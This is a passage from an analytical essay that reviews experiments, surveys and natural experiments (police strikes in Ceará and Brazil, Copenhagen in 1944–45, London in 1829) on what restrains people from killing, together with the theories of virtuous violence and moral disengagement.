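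Across four experiments, people who were more bothered by the harmless stabbings were also more likely to condemn someone for killing one person to save several. How much other people's pain bothered them predicted their answers less well. This is only weak evidence that empathy matters little in moral judgment, because someone suffers in these dilemmas whichever option people choose, so a person who hates suffering has no obvious reason to prefer either.

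A fifth experiment avoided the problem by asking about mercy killings, in which only one person dies. Three groups considered 23 ways of killing a dying man at his request, including pills, a pillow and a shotgun. One group rated how upsetting each would be to act out in a film, another how much suffering it would cause, and the third how wrong it would be. Miller and Cushman report that the first two ratings together explained about 70 per cent of the variation in the third, and that each contributed independently. So people object to both the physical act of killing and the victim's suffering.

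Cen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *伤害厌恶的二因素结构及其抑制攻击的机制* ("The two-factor structure of harm aversion"), asked which of the two aversions predicts whether people actually hurt someone. They first had students choose between pairs of options in ten stories, each with two versions. In one story, a classmate keeps provoking you. In the conflict version, where the two aversions favour different choices, you can beat up a dummy that stands for him, or let your friends beat him up and then see his bruised face in class for days. In the agreement version, where both aversions favour the same choice, you can abuse him online and watch him become miserable, or spend all your pocket money on extra lessons to take your mind off him.

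Let *O* be the chance that outcome aversion decides a student's choice, and *A* the chance that action aversion decides it when outcome aversion doesn't. In the agreement version, either one is enough to make the student avoid the violent act. In the conflict version, only action aversion does, because a student who can't bear to see the bruises will hit the dummy. This gives:

Avoids violence, agreement version: *O* + (1 − *O*)*A*

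Avoids violence, conflict version: (1 − *O*)*A*

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one leaves *O*, and dividing the lower line by 1 − *O* gives *A*. A sample of 287 students avoided the violent act, on average, 72 per cent of the time in the agreement version and about 38 per cent in the conflict version. Those averages imply an *O* of about 0.34 and an *A* of about 0.57. *O* and *A* were almost unrelated across students, which suggests that they measure different things.

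Two weeks after taking this test, 107 other students came to a laboratory and chose, 40 times, whether to give a stranger a painful electric shock for three to five yuan. The stranger could not shock them back. The stranger did not actually receive any shocks, but the researchers tried to convince the students otherwise, including by giving each student real shocks to find their pain threshold. On average, the students chose to shock the stranger 48 per cent of the time.

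Students with more outcome aversion gave somewhat fewer shocks (a correlation of −0.24), while action aversion was almost uncorrelated with the number of shocks (−0.01). Cen and colleagues suspect this is because pressing a key is not a typical act of violence, which fits what Cushman had said about buttons. In a separate questionnaire study of 423 students, both aversions were associated with less physical aggression, but the link was twice as strong for outcome aversion.

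Just before each choice, the students also rated how morally appropriate the shock would be, and those who found the shocks more appropriate gave many more of them. Cen and colleagues treat this as moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people avoid condemning themselves for harm they do. They think outcome aversion works partly by making such excuses harder to believe. They may be right, but a student who had already decided to take the money had good reason to call the shock appropriate, so the excuse may have come after the decision.

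The scoring method doesn't work for students who avoid violence in every agreement version. Their answers make the upper line equal to 1, and the algebra then forces *A* to be 1 unless *O* already is. The researchers couldn't get a meaningful score from these students, so they left out 54 who would otherwise have joined the sample of 287. The excluded students were presumably the least likely to push a colleague off a cliff.

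Unlike action aversion, outcome aversion could stop the man on the path from loosening a handrail bolt as well as from pushing, if he thinks about what the fall will do to his colleague. But its effect in the shock experiment was small, and half of the offers still ended in a shock.

### Ten euros or a mouse

In Bonn, the economists Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, put a mouse's life at stake instead of using fake shocks. According to the instructions quoted in Econlib's *Of Mice and Men* (2013), the mouse was young and healthy, lived with a few others and could expect to live about two more years. Participants saw a picture of a mouse and a video of how it would die slowly in gas. They could then take 10 euros and let it die, or give up the money and save it.

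Of the 124 people who made this choice once, on their own, 46 per cent took the money. Falk and Szech also gave some people a list of rising prices, up to 50 euros. According to *Markets Tempt*, a web page that quotes the paper's results, 27.1 per cent of them refused every price. The earlier calculation of a killer's costs and benefits implied that everyone has a price. The refusals are only limited evidence against this, because 50 euros is a small sum.

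Other participants bargained in pairs. If a buyer and a seller agreed on how to split 20 euros, they kept the money and the mouse died. Over ten rounds, 72 per cent of the sellers accepted 10 euros or less at least once. In a bigger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013) reports that 76 per cent were willing to trade and that the average price of a mouse was only 5.10 euros. Even so, between a fifth and a quarter of the traders in each market never made a deal.

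Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. In *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), a University of Bonn press release, Falk suggests that traders excuse themselves by thinking that someone else will buy or sell if they don't, which is often true in a crowded market.

In *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, Breyer and Weimann (2014) thought the conclusion was backwards. Shoppers rarely haggle. They look at a price and decide whether to pay it, as people in the individual condition did. Breyer and Weimann also pointed out that about the same share of mice died when people chose alone (45.9 per cent) as when they bargained in pairs (47.7 per cent).

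Falk and Szech answered that a trade needs two willing people. If 45.9 per cent of people are willing to trade at 10 euros, two willing people should meet only 21 per cent of the time (0.459 × 0.459), yet 47.7 per cent of the mice died. But Breyer and Weimann are right that this calculation assumes both sides must settle for 10 euros. A seller who would let the mouse die for 4 euros can leave 16 for a buyer with more scruples, and the mouse still dies. The same reasoning applies to murder, since a person who doesn't much mind killing can make it worthwhile for someone who does.

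They also objected that, although Falk and Szech wrote about people "willing to kill a mouse", nobody in the experiment killed anything. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that were going to die unless somebody saved them, and the researchers bought and housed the ones that people spared. Taking the money therefore meant declining to rescue a mouse, whereas Rastignac's mandarin would have lived if nobody had wished him dead.

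### The market or the repetition

In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) noted that the people in Bonn who chose alone did so once, while those in the markets had ten rounds. Either the haggling or the repetition could have lowered their standards. To separate the two, the researchers ran an experiment in Zurich, with a different victim, in which people chose alone or in a market, either once or repeatedly. Participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs, but if they did, the experimenters would not donate 60 francs to a charity that pays for operations on leprosy patients in India. These donations were also real, and the total was enough for 181 operations.

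Of the study's 666 participants, 404 made the choices. Another 200 only received whatever share of the money somebody else gave them, and 62 answered a separate question about norms. The table shows the proportion who would take 10 francs (10 euros in Bonn) or less.

| | Bonn (a mouse) | Zurich (an operation) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose individually, once | 46% | 41% |
| Bargained in pairs, once | not run | 42% |
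| Chose individually, ten times | not run | 69% |
| Bargained in pairs, ten times | 72% | 75% |

Bargaining made almost no difference. Repetition made a large one, whether or not people bargained.

Part of this arises because both teams classed each person by the lowest price he or she accepted in any of the ten rounds, so one lapse could determine the result. Someone who gives in one time in ten will probably turn down a single offer, but has a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of giving in at least once over ten rounds. Using each person's typical price instead reduced the share in the repeated conditions to 57 per cent, which is still well above 41.

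People who changed their minds between rounds account for the rest. About 40 per cent of those who chose individually ten times named the same price every time, and they were no greedier than people who had chosen once. Of the other 57, 24 accepted 10 francs or less even in their most generous round, and 51 did so in their least generous one. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may have felt that behaving well in one round allowed them to behave badly in another. The rules may have encouraged this, since only one of the ten rounds counted and each bad choice had a nine in ten chance of having no effect.

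An experiment that gives people a single chance to harm someone will make them look safer than they are. A man who walks a cliff path with his rival every week has to resist pushing him every time, because one lapse is enough to kill. But this applies only partly to murder, because most people's attitude to it probably doesn't change from week to week as their attitude to 10 francs does.

The 62 people who answered the question about norms had to say how most people would rate someone who took 20 francs at the cost of the donation. They earned 10 francs if they guessed the most common answer in their session. Sixty-one guessed that most people would call it socially inappropriate, with 32 choosing the strongest available wording, and the other chose "neutral".

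Yet of the 102 people who chose individually and only once, 63 were willing to take the money at some price up to 20 francs. They were usually sharing the money with another participant, which gave them a small excuse that the raters had not considered. Even so, about six in ten were willing to break a rule that practically everybody recognised when there was no penalty for doing so. In Bicchieri's terms, they had the normative expectation but may have lacked the empirical one, because they had no information that other people were turning the money down.

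This result can't be used to predict murder, because most people let charities go without 60 francs on any ordinary day and never think of it as harming someone, whereas pushing a man off a cliff takes away a life he already has. The experiment does show that believing an act is generally condemned isn't enough to stop people from doing it. A norm needs stronger support than that, which the norm against killing often has.

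### Stealing with the ring on

Glaucon predicted that anyone with the ring of invisibility would take what he liked from the market. Faillo, Rizzolli and Tontrup, in *Why Do People Respect Property?*, designed an experiment around that prediction. Each participant could give lottery tickets to a passive partner or take the partner's tickets away. The procedure was double-blind, so neither the partner nor the experimenters could tell who had taken tickets. This comes closer to the ring's invisibility than most laboratory studies do, because a participant who is hidden from other participants may still worry about what the researcher thinks.

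People respected each other's property anyway. They were more likely to respect tickets their partner had earned through a laboratory task than tickets their partner had bought and brought along. Fear of being caught can't explain that difference, because the thief was equally safe in both cases. It seems to reflect a judgement about what the partner deserved. Glaucon could still object that a lottery ticket is worth far less than a throne, and that it is easier to be decent when little is at stake.

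Anonymity has produced much worse behaviour elsewhere. KNKX (2012), a public radio station, describes an experiment on 1,352 children trick-or-treating around Seattle. The anonymity of a costume made them readier to steal sweets and even money, and in the right circumstances virtually all of them would join in. Scott Fraser, one of the researchers, took this as evidence that circumstances matter more than character. However, children in costume on Halloween are very different from sober adults in a laboratory, and following other children into mischief is different from deciding alone.

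Whether the victim is a particular person also seems to matter. Technology Networks' *Generous People Are Still Happy To Steal From a Group* describes evidence that people who treat individuals generously may still steal from a group. A murder victim is always a particular person, as is a partner who has just earned his tickets in the next room.

### Wanting someone dead

All these experiments tempt people with small sums of money, but most real killers have a different motive. The University of Cambridge reports that, among the Zurich teenagers in its study, thoughts of killing came from being hurt or humiliated by other people, while money trouble and parents' separation had no significant effect. The criminologist Manuel Eisner distinguished between conditions that make people angry and conditions that make them vengeful. The Dayton Daily News repeats some estimates that 90 per cent of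 murderers believe their victims deserve to die. Participants in the Bonn experiment had no grievance against the mouse, so that experiment can't show how hating a victim affects people's restraint.

Surveys of homicidal fantasies at least cover victims whom people hate. In 1993, the psychologists Douglas Kenrick and Virgil Sheets asked university students whether they had ever thought about killing someone. In one of their samples, 79 per cent of the men and 66 per cent of the women said they had, according to Iowa State University's *Offenders' deadly thoughts may hold answer to reducing crime*. David Buss later asked 5,000 people the question, and 91 per cent of the men and 84 per cent of the women had vividly imagined a killing at least once.

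Since hardly any of these people will ever kill anyone, wanting someone dead is a very poor predictor of murder. One reason may be that most of the wishes don't last. The criminologist Matt DeLisi says that the typical homicidal thought comes during a dispute and goes away once the person cools down. A restraint that lasted only ten minutes would prevent many of these killings, but it would be less useful against the man on the cliff path, who has wanted the job for a year.

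In Crabb's study *The material culture of homicidal fantasies* (2000), most of the undergraduates who had imagined killing someone imagined using a weapon such as a gun, knife or club, and few imagined using their hands. They rated weapons as easier to use. This might reflect action aversion if they meant that weapons were easier on the conscience, but a gun is also a more practical way to kill someone who is bigger than you.

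Duntley and Buss (2011) argue in *Homicide Adaptations* that killing sometimes helped our ancestors to survive and have children, for example by removing rivals, and that people therefore evolved psychological mechanisms for it. On this theory, a person who fantasises about killing is rehearsing how it might go and what the consequences would be. Those who only fantasise have decided that the consequences would be too severe, and many might kill if they were milder. The surveys fit this theory and DeLisi's description equally well, since someone could tick the same box after a passing burst of anger or after abandoning a plan.

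Buss also asked his participants what had held them back. According to a retelling on SleuthSayers (2019), a blog by crime writers, a common answer was the fear of being caught and sent to prison. That fits the theory that Duntley and Buss propose, since prison is one of the risks of killing. But people often don't know what held them back, and a man describing an old grudge may enjoy claiming that only fear of punishment stopped him.

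## What happens to killing when police withdraw

In David Buss's surveys, people commonly said that fear of prison had stopped them from killing. If that is true, killings should rise when the police stop work, and police strikes are the nearest thing to a real test of it. Comparisons between places can mislead because governments tend to hire more officers where there is more crime, so a city can have many police and many murders even if the police prevent some killings. A strike over pay mostly avoids this, since its date depends on wage talks rather than on the murder rate.

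### What a strike removes

A police strike gives a killer much less protection than the ring of Gyges. Aziani (2022), in *What happens when the police go on strike?*, points out that a killer still risks retaliation, and that detectives are unlikely to drop a murder case once the strike is over. His neighbours may also know what he did. But the strike does remove or reduce the risk that a patrol will interrupt the killing or catch him as he leaves.

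Strikes also give people new reasons to kill. Looters may use violence, shopkeepers may use it against looters, and a gang that expects an attack may strike first. So a rise in killing during a strike doesn't come only from people who already wanted to kill. In Brazil, where most of the evidence comes from, a strike could also prevent some deaths, because the police there kill many people and criminals kill many officers.

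### Twelve days in Ceará

Ceará is a state in north-eastern Brazil with nearly 9 million residents. The Military Police, a uniformed force, patrols the streets, while a smaller Civil Police investigates crimes. The constitution forbids the Military Police to strike, but its officers went on strike on 19 February 2020 after rejecting a pay offer and returned to work on 2 March.

Nobody knows exactly how many officers took part. Police associations, which had an interest in a high figure, put the share at 65 per cent, and the state government neither confirmed this nor gave a figure of its own. That would be about 13,400 of some 20,600 officers. Up to 2,500 soldiers came to replace them, so Aziani estimates that policing fell by roughly half.

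Aziani fitted a statistical model to 267 weeks of homicide counts, from January 2015 to the day before the strike. The model predicts each week's count from the weeks just before it and from the same season in earlier years. Aziani then used it to estimate how many people would have been killed if the police had stayed at work.

| Week | Forecast | 99% range of forecast | Recorded | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
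| 19–25 February | 68 | 38–115 | 201 | 197% |
| 26 February–3 March | 65 | 35–116 | 137 | 110% |

A second forecasting method, which is less affected by unusual weeks, predicted slightly fewer deaths, so its estimated rises were larger, at 252 and 144 per cent. Together the two methods give the study's headline range of 110 to 250 per cent. The police were back at work on the last two of the fourteen days, so the figures slightly understate the rise during the strike.

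Aziani also compared Ceará with Alagoas, another violent state in the region, whose police did not strike. Homicides in Ceará rose from an average of 48 a week over the previous seven and a half months to 169 a week during the strike, 3.5 times as many. In Alagoas they rose from 23 to 37, or 1.6 times as many, perhaps because carnival fell in the first of the two weeks. Dividing 3.5 by 1.6 suggests that the strike itself slightly more than doubled the killing. Aziani reports a smaller rise, of 76 to 105 per cent, but those figures are differences in logarithms read as percentages. Converted properly, they are rises of 114 to 184 per cent, which is much closer to the forecasts.

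The first full week after the strike had 72 homicides, against a forecast of 69. The comparison with Alagoas suggests that killing stayed somewhat high for a month, possibly because of revenge, but most of the extra killing stopped almost as soon as the patrols came back. Andenaes's chain reaction of weakening inhibitions would probably take longer than twelve days to start and longer than a week to undo. The strike looks more like a brief opportunity for people who were already prepared to kill.

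### Why other studies find smaller rises

*When the State steps down* (Mancha, 2022) used daily death records to study 29 Military Police strikes in Brazil since 2000, comparing states where police were on strike with states where they weren't. Homicides were about 45 per cent higher on strike days, with a margin of error from 14 to 77 per cent. *Police and Crime* (Cardoso and Resende, 2018) looked at 13 strikes between 2010 and 2014 and found a rise of only 16 per cent.

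Most of the gap between those two figures arises because Cardoso and Resende used monthly data, while the strikes they studied lasted between 2 and 12 days. If killings double for six days of a 30-day month and stay normal for the rest, the monthly total rises by only 20 per cent. The strikes averaged a little over four days, so if all the extra deaths fell on strike days, a 16 per cent rise over the month means that killings roughly doubled while the police were out.

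That would make their result higher than Mancha's. One likely reason for the difference is that Cardoso and Resende picked strikes that newspapers had reported as serious disturbances or that needed federal intervention, so quiet strikes were less likely to get into their sample. Mancha used a list kept by a trade union research institute, which should include more of the quiet ones. Some of the killing may also have continued after the officers went back. A monthly total would include those deaths, but a count covering only strike days would not.

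Ceará's 2020 police strike was an extreme case even for Brazil, because two gangs were at war there. Mancha found that killing rose less during an earlier strike in the state, over the new year of 2012, when a single gang dominated its drug trade.

There is little evidence from outside Brazil. An American study of police strikes in the 1960s and 1970s, by the sociologist Erdwin Pfuhl, found no clear effect on burglary, theft or robbery, and it didn't cover murder. Aziani warns against expecting equally large rises in killing where policing falls less abruptly, and suggests that the findings may apply to other places with criminal groups, a lot of lethal violence and politicised police. A country with few armed gangs probably has fewer people who would take advantage of a police withdrawal.

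### Who died

Men made up 96 per cent of the extra deaths in the 29 police strikes Mancha studied, and guns caused 95 per cent of them. Neither killings of women nor killings in people's homes clearly rose. Couples and relatives must have kept quarrelling during the strikes, when police were less likely to come to the door. If patrols were mainly what kept people from killing their families, such killings should have increased.

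This is fairly weak evidence of a restraint that doesn't depend on police. The estimate for killings at home is imprecise, so a modest rise could have gone unnoticed. Street patrols wouldn't see a murder inside a home even without a strike. And a man who kills his wife at home is the obvious suspect once police return to work, so the strike did little to protect him from being caught.

Mancha also looked at 194 strikes by the Civil Police, the detectives. These lasted 20 days on average, more than twice as long as the patrol strikes, but homicides were only about 6 per cent higher, a difference that could be chance. Cardoso and Resende report that Brazil solves only about 5 per cent of its homicides in normal times, so a detectives' strike doesn't change a killer's chance of being caught very much. The result therefore doesn't show that killers don't care about being investigated, and the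 same strike might have a much larger effect in a country that solves most of its murders.

Mancha argues that patrols prevent killings even when hardly anyone goes to prison for murder, because they make war less profitable for gangs. Suppose two gangs split a drug territory worth 100, so each has 50. The stronger gang has a 70 per cent chance of winning the whole territory in a war but would lose 10 in men and weapons, so war is worth 60 to it if the police stay away. If the police step in, it loses another 40. When the chance of that is one in two, the expected value of war is 40, less than the 50 the gang already has, so it keeps the peace. During a police strike the chance might fall to one in ten, which raises the value of war to 56, and the gang attacks.

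The weaker gang can anticipate this. Neither gang can rely on the other's promise to leave things as they are, so even a gang that would rather not fight has a reason to shoot first. Similarly, in the prospectors' camp, a man prepares to kill because he thinks his partner might.

To check whether gangs were behind the killing, Mancha searched the state's court records for the names of homicide victims in Fortaleza, Ceará's capital. The paper's best-known finding is that suspected gang members made up about 70 per cent of those who died in the districts the gangs were fighting over. However, the paper describes this figure as a share of the deaths in its abstract but as a share of the increase in deaths in its introduction.

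During the 2020 strike, homicides rose by 0.878 a day more in a disputed district than in other districts. Homicides of people with a suspicious court record rose by 0.610 a day more. The 70 per cent figure is 0.610 divided by 0.878, which is 69 per cent, so it is a share of the increase.

"Suspected gang member" is also a loose description, because the court cases that counted include domestic violence, fraud and traffic offences as well as drug trafficking and robbery. On the strictest of Mancha's three lists, which leaves out the first three, the share falls to 51 per cent. Among all identified murder victims in Ceará between 2014 and 2020, 53 per cent had a record on the broad list and 44 per cent on the strict one. So the extra victims during the strike were more likely than usual to have a criminal record, but not by a huge amount.

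The records also cover only the victims, so they give no direct evidence about who killed them. A gang war is still the best explanation for most of the rise in the disputed districts, given the guns, the streets where people died and the smaller effect in 2012. But a third to a half of the extra victims there had no relevant record. Some may have been gang members who had never been through the courts, and some may have been bystanders. The data also don't rule out that a few ordinary people used the strike to settle a grudge.

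If gangs did do most of the killing, the strike is a poor test of whether people have an inner restraint against it. Gang members may have had no norm against killing a rival, or even a norm that required it, and with the police gone they could do what they already thought acceptable. We can learn very little from their behaviour about how someone who thinks killing is wrong would act when nobody is watching.

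### How many people could have killed

Ceará had 338 homicides during the two weeks of the strike, which puts a limit on how many people killed anyone. If a different resident committed each one, about one in 26,600 of the state's 9 million people killed someone.

Several people can take part in one killing, and in gang attacks they often do. If every victim had five killers and none of them killed twice, there would have been 1,690 killers, or about one resident in 5,300. That estimate is surely too high, but even then more than 99.98 per cent of residents would have killed nobody.

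With one killer for each victim, the strike compares with the forecast like this:

| | Homicides in two weeks | Residents who killed nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast without a strike | 133 | 99.9985% |
| Recorded during the strike | 338 | 99.9962% |

Homicides rose by more than 150 per cent, while the share of people who refrained from killing fell by about 0.002 percentage points. A full year at the rate seen during the police strike would have meant nearly 8,800 homicides. That would have been a catastrophe, but even if a different person had committed each one, 99.9 per cent of the population would have killed no one.

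Most people have no wish to kill anyone in a given fortnight, so the small number of killers doesn't prove that nearly everybody has a conscience. A better measure would be the share of killers among people who seriously wanted somebody dead, but nobody knows how many such people there were. If one resident in a thousand did, that is 9,000 people, and at most 4 per cent of them killed (again assuming one killer for each death). If only 1,000 people did, up to a third of them killed. The same death toll could therefore come from a population with strong inner restraints or from one in which many of the people with a motive killed.

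### Copenhagen without police

Denmark went without police for much longer. On 19 September 1944 the German occupiers seized the country's police stations and deported about 2,000 officers to camps in Germany. The rest, a large majority of the force, went into hiding. The occupiers made no serious effort to replace them, and Copenhagen had no regular police until the German surrender in May 1945.

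The best witness is Trolle (1945), who ran a public prosecutor's office in Copenhagen and described the period in *Syv Maaneder uden Politi* ("Seven months without police"). The courts, the prisons and his office were still working, though his office had no detectives and hardly any staff. At first citizens caught thieves themselves, and beat them or poured water over them. From late October there was an unarmed guard corps, which began with about 30 men on duty at a time for the whole city and eventually grew to about a thousand. Sanctions never disappeared completely, but anyone who got away from the scene of a crime probably escaped punishment.

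Robbery rose sharply. Trolle counted about 100 reported robberies in November 1944 alone, compared with 10 in all of 1939 and 116 in all of 1943. The war had already pushed crime up by 1943, so that year is the fairer comparison, and the monthly rate was still about ten times as high. The robberies were also more dangerous. Before the war, a typical robber knocked over a prosperous drinker on his way home, whereas now men with revolvers held up banks, post offices and people in the street. Victims sometimes handed over their money to a robber armed only with a tobacco pipe.

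The courts passed harsher sentences, with little success. Trolle concluded that a good chance of being caught deters people more than a severe punishment they are unlikely to receive. But even the ordinary police had solved only 13 of the robberies reported in 1943, about one in nine.

Trolle thought the crime wave had grown partly through imitation. The first robbers took advantage of the missing police, and weaker characters joined in when they saw how well it worked. This is close to the chain reaction that Andenaes described. Robberies peaked in late February 1945, with more than 170 in two weeks, and fell to 99 in April. Political groups carried out about a third of the robberies at the peak and a somewhat larger share in April. Trolle guessed that robbery had been a kind of fashion that wore off, and that it would have settled at a level far above normal. He admitted that the number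 might have fallen only because people stopped reporting robberies.

The figures for killing are much harder to interpret. Trolle arranged for the Institute of Forensic Medicine to send him lists of the people whose bodies it received after violent deaths. There were 20 in the first month, and the rate was about one a day for the first few months, rising to nearly two a day in late February and more than four a day by late April. But the great majority of these deaths were political killings, in a city where the resistance shot informers and the Germans and their helpers shot Danes in reprisal. The evening after somebody killed a German soldier on a street corner, people in a car fired on those standing at the same corner and killed four.

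There were ordinary murders as well. Three or four happened close together around February. In one, youths strangled and robbed an old man, and in another, a man hit his wife with a hammer and strangled her with a belt. In November somebody murdered a couple in their flat, most likely because the man knew too much about a large robbery. Murders like this are to be expected without police, and Trolle wrote that anyone who killed a witness could be fairly sure of getting away with it. Rumours that men were attacking women all over the city seem to have been false, since very few women went to hospital after a sexual assault, although many victims would not have gone anyway.

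Ordinary murder clearly didn't become common the way robbery did. If it had gone from rare to routine, a prosecutor whose young assistants had to investigate each case themselves would have noticed. This suggests that police did more to hold back robbery than murder, and that most people who would rob a stranger at gunpoint when the police were gone would still not set out to kill him. But a smaller rise, even a doubling, could easily be hidden in these numbers. The lists were incomplete because some bodies never reached the institute, and a private murder could pass for a political one. The underground newspapers at first reported the woman's murder as political, and only questioning the neighbours led to her husband.

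Moral and social restraints also remained in Copenhagen. People shared an enemy and helped to arrest thieves, and daily life went on surprisingly normally. Trolle remembered bridge players pocketing their winnings and joking that they were now off to meet the robbers. Seven months without police is a better test of whether norms decay than twelve days in Ceará, but people expected the police back when the war ended, so they had not really adapted to living without them.

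### When London got its police

London provides the opposite case, a large increase in police. Before September 1829 it had fewer than 150 paid police officers, who mainly followed up reported crimes. The government then created the Metropolitan Police, which began with 1,000 men and had more than 3,000 by the following May. Their main task was to prevent crime by being visible, and they walked small fixed beats at a steady 2.5 miles an hour.

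Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2019), in *The Impact of the First Professional Police Forces on Crime*, used trial records from the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, to estimate the new police force's effect on crime. The force initially covered only the area within about seven miles of Charing Cross, excluding the old City of London. They compared the change in trials for crimes committed inside that area with the change for crimes committed outside it. Robbery trials fell by more than 40 per cent, but homicide trials showed no consistent change.

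Trials only count killers who end up in court, so the apparent match with Copenhagen, where robbery seemed to depend on the police and killing did not, may be misleading. Suppose there were 50 killings a year before the reform and 40 per cent led to a trial, making 20 trials. If killings then fell to 40 and the new police brought half of them to court, there would still be 20 trials, and the records would not show that ten fewer people were killed each year. The new police could also have brought a larger share of robberies to court, so robbery may have fallen by more than 40 per cent.

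Bindler and Hjalmarsson partly addressed this problem with a second source, the daily reports of London's police offices, which included unsolved crimes. Violent crime overall fell in those reports. However, that category covers much more than homicide, and the reports don't give the location of each crime, so the researchers could only compare London before and after 1829. They also studied the English and Welsh counties, which set up police forces between 1839 and 1857. Prosecutions for violent crime fell by 18 per cent in counties with relatively large forces, close to the recommended one officer for every 1,000 people. Smaller forces had no overall effect.

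The new police may well have prevented some murders, but the trial records are too imprecise to show it. London does show that a city of well over a million people could have almost no police without most of its residents killing each other. But killing still had consequences there, because London had magistrates, night watchmen and rewards for catching criminals, and it hanged murderers both before and after 1829.

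## Killing that social norms permit or require

Police strikes remove some of the sanctions for killing but leave the norm against it in place. In war, feuds and genocide, by contrast, a community permits or demands certain killings and may punish people who refuse. If people have a restraint that doesn't depend on the community's rules, some should still hold back.

### Violence as a duty

The anthropologist Alan Fiske and his former student Tage Rai think it is unusual to kill for personal gain, as Glaucon's shepherd does for a throne and the man on the cliff path does for a promotion. In *Virtuous Violence* (2014), they argue that most people who hurt or kill someone believe they ought to. Sullivan's *The 'Breaking Bad' Syndrome?* (2014), a UCLA press release, reports that they drew on a wide range of earlier research, including thousands of interviews with violent offenders.

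In The Marshall Project's interview *Can Violence Be Virtuous?*, Fiske defines morality as making relationships right by the standards of one's own culture. By this definition, a mother who smacks a disobedient child can be acting morally in her own eyes, and so can a gang leader who confronts a dealer for selling his members bad drugs and ends up shooting him. The interviewer says the book shows that vendettas account for more than half of urban homicides.

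In a traditional feud, the same rules can require some killings and forbid others. In the highlands of northern Albania, customary law obliged a murdered man's family to avenge him, and neighbours despised a man who failed to do so. The same law protected women and children from the avengers and forbade a host to harm his guest.

Codes of honour can be just as selective. In 1994 the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett reported that white men in the American South were more likely than other Americans to approve of violence in self-defence, in answer to an insult and in disciplining children, but no more likely to approve of violence in general.

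Honour killings are harder to explain by self-interest than most murders. A brother who kills his sister because the family thinks she has disgraced it may love her, and he seldom gains anything from her death except his relatives' respect. If he refuses to kill her, he faces an informal sanction. Sullivan notes that people close to a man in this position will call him weak and cowardly.

*Socially-Sanctioned Group Violence*, a chapter from a book on moral beliefs and war, groups punishment and war with slavery, human sacrifice and ritual cannibalism. Societies on every continent practised all five, and generally thought the same acts wrong outside the approved setting. Only a small minority commits the violence that a society bans, whereas most people take part in, or at least tolerate, the violence it approves. The chapter argues that moral beliefs normally strengthen people's inhibitions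 against violence, but that social approval lowers "the conscious part of the internal barrier to violence". When a society bans the practice again, its moral beliefs strengthen the inhibition again.

### Motive or excuse

The obvious objection to Fiske and Rai is that killers have a strong motive to call their actions justified. Rai answers, as quoted by Sullivan, that the book is about what motivates people "in the first place", rather than how they excuse themselves later. This restates the claim without supporting it. Honour killings and feuds are better evidence, because relatives often demand them beforehand. But the killer may be acting out of fear of the relatives' contempt, even if he privately thinks the killing is wrong.

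Rai suggested a more useful test in *Most violence in the world is motivated by personal morality*, published in Quartz. People who know they are doing wrong should behave better on camera, but a police officer who thinks he is right to beat a suspect may not care who sees it. In a large trial in Washington, DC, published in 2017, body cameras had no detectable effect on how often officers used force. Rai would expect this result, but it would also occur if most of the force was lawful or officers forgot about the cameras.

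The theory may also explain too much. Knight (2015), in a review of *Virtuous Violence*, complains that Fiske and Rai lump together a vast range of practices, from initiation rites to armed robbery. If a robber who shoots a cashier is trying to raise his standing among his friends, it is hard to think of a killing that would count against the theory. In a chapter summary, *The prevailing wisdom*, Fiske and Rai (2014) do allow for other motives, writing that people usually have several at once, some pushing towards violence and some against it. It is easier to accept that moral motives are common in violence than that they are nearly always the main one.

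### How people disengage their conscience

An excuse can matter even if it isn't the motive, because a person may need one before he can act. Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement is about how this works. He thought that people normally avoid cruelty because they would condemn themselves for it, but that they can switch this self-condemnation off while keeping the same moral standards. Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, describes eight ways of doing it:

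- **Moral justification.** A soldier comes to see killing as a way to protect his country from ruthless oppressors.
- **Euphemism.** Military planners call a bombing raid "servicing the target".
- **Favourable comparison.** A terrorist compares his bomb with the greater cruelties that his own people have suffered.
- **Displaced responsibility.** Nazi camp commandants claimed that they were only carrying out orders.
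- **Diffused responsibility.** A prison guard who strapped condemned men's legs to the chair in a gas chamber said he wasn't the executioner.
- **Ignoring the harm.** An arms dealer said of what his customers did with his weapons, "I don't ever want to know that."
- **Dehumanisation.** Greek torturers called their victims "worms".
- **Blaming the victim.** A man in a long quarrel picks out one of his enemy's reprisals and treats it as the start of the whole thing.

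Bandura thought the change was usually gradual. The prison guard helped at 126 executions. At first he thought about them after he got home, but by the end an execution was "just another job".

Bandura held that conscience opposes killing and has to be silenced, whereas Fiske and Rai argue that it usually motivates the killing. The theories overlap on moral justification, since Bandura agreed that a killer with a noble cause may feel proud of himself. They disagree more clearly about dehumanisation, because someone who wants to punish a victim must see the victim as a person who can deserve and understand punishment, not as a lower animal.

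*Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (Rai, Valdesolo and Graham, 2017) reports five online experiments that tested this with Americans. In one, 363 people imagined that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb, either for $2 million or to punish him for recruiting poor young women into prostitution. The researchers described him either as John, an ambitious but insecure 29-year-old, or as "a man". The table shows how willing people were to do it, on a scale from 1 to 7.

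| Reason for breaking his thumb | Described as John | Described as "a man" |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 3.90 | 4.64 |
| Punishment | 4.13 | 4.04 |

Dehumanizing the stranger made people more willing to hurt him for money but not as punishment. However, the difference between the two effects was not quite statistically significant, so this experiment alone doesn't establish much.

In another experiment, with a clearer result, people who imagined pricking a stranger's finger for $10 then rated him as less able to think and feel than people who hadn't imagined hurting him did. Imagining the same act as punishment for an evil man did not lower people's ratings of his mind, and it raised them if he was asleep.

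The injuries in these experiments were hypothetical, and mild compared with killing. The researchers also counted only the denial of thoughts and feelings as dehumanisation, so calling people rats would not necessarily qualify. Critics thought this definition was too narrow, but Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2018) answered in *Reply to Fincher et al* that the precision was deliberate. The experiments support a distinction between violence for gain and violence that people think is right, but they can't show how much real violence is of each kind.

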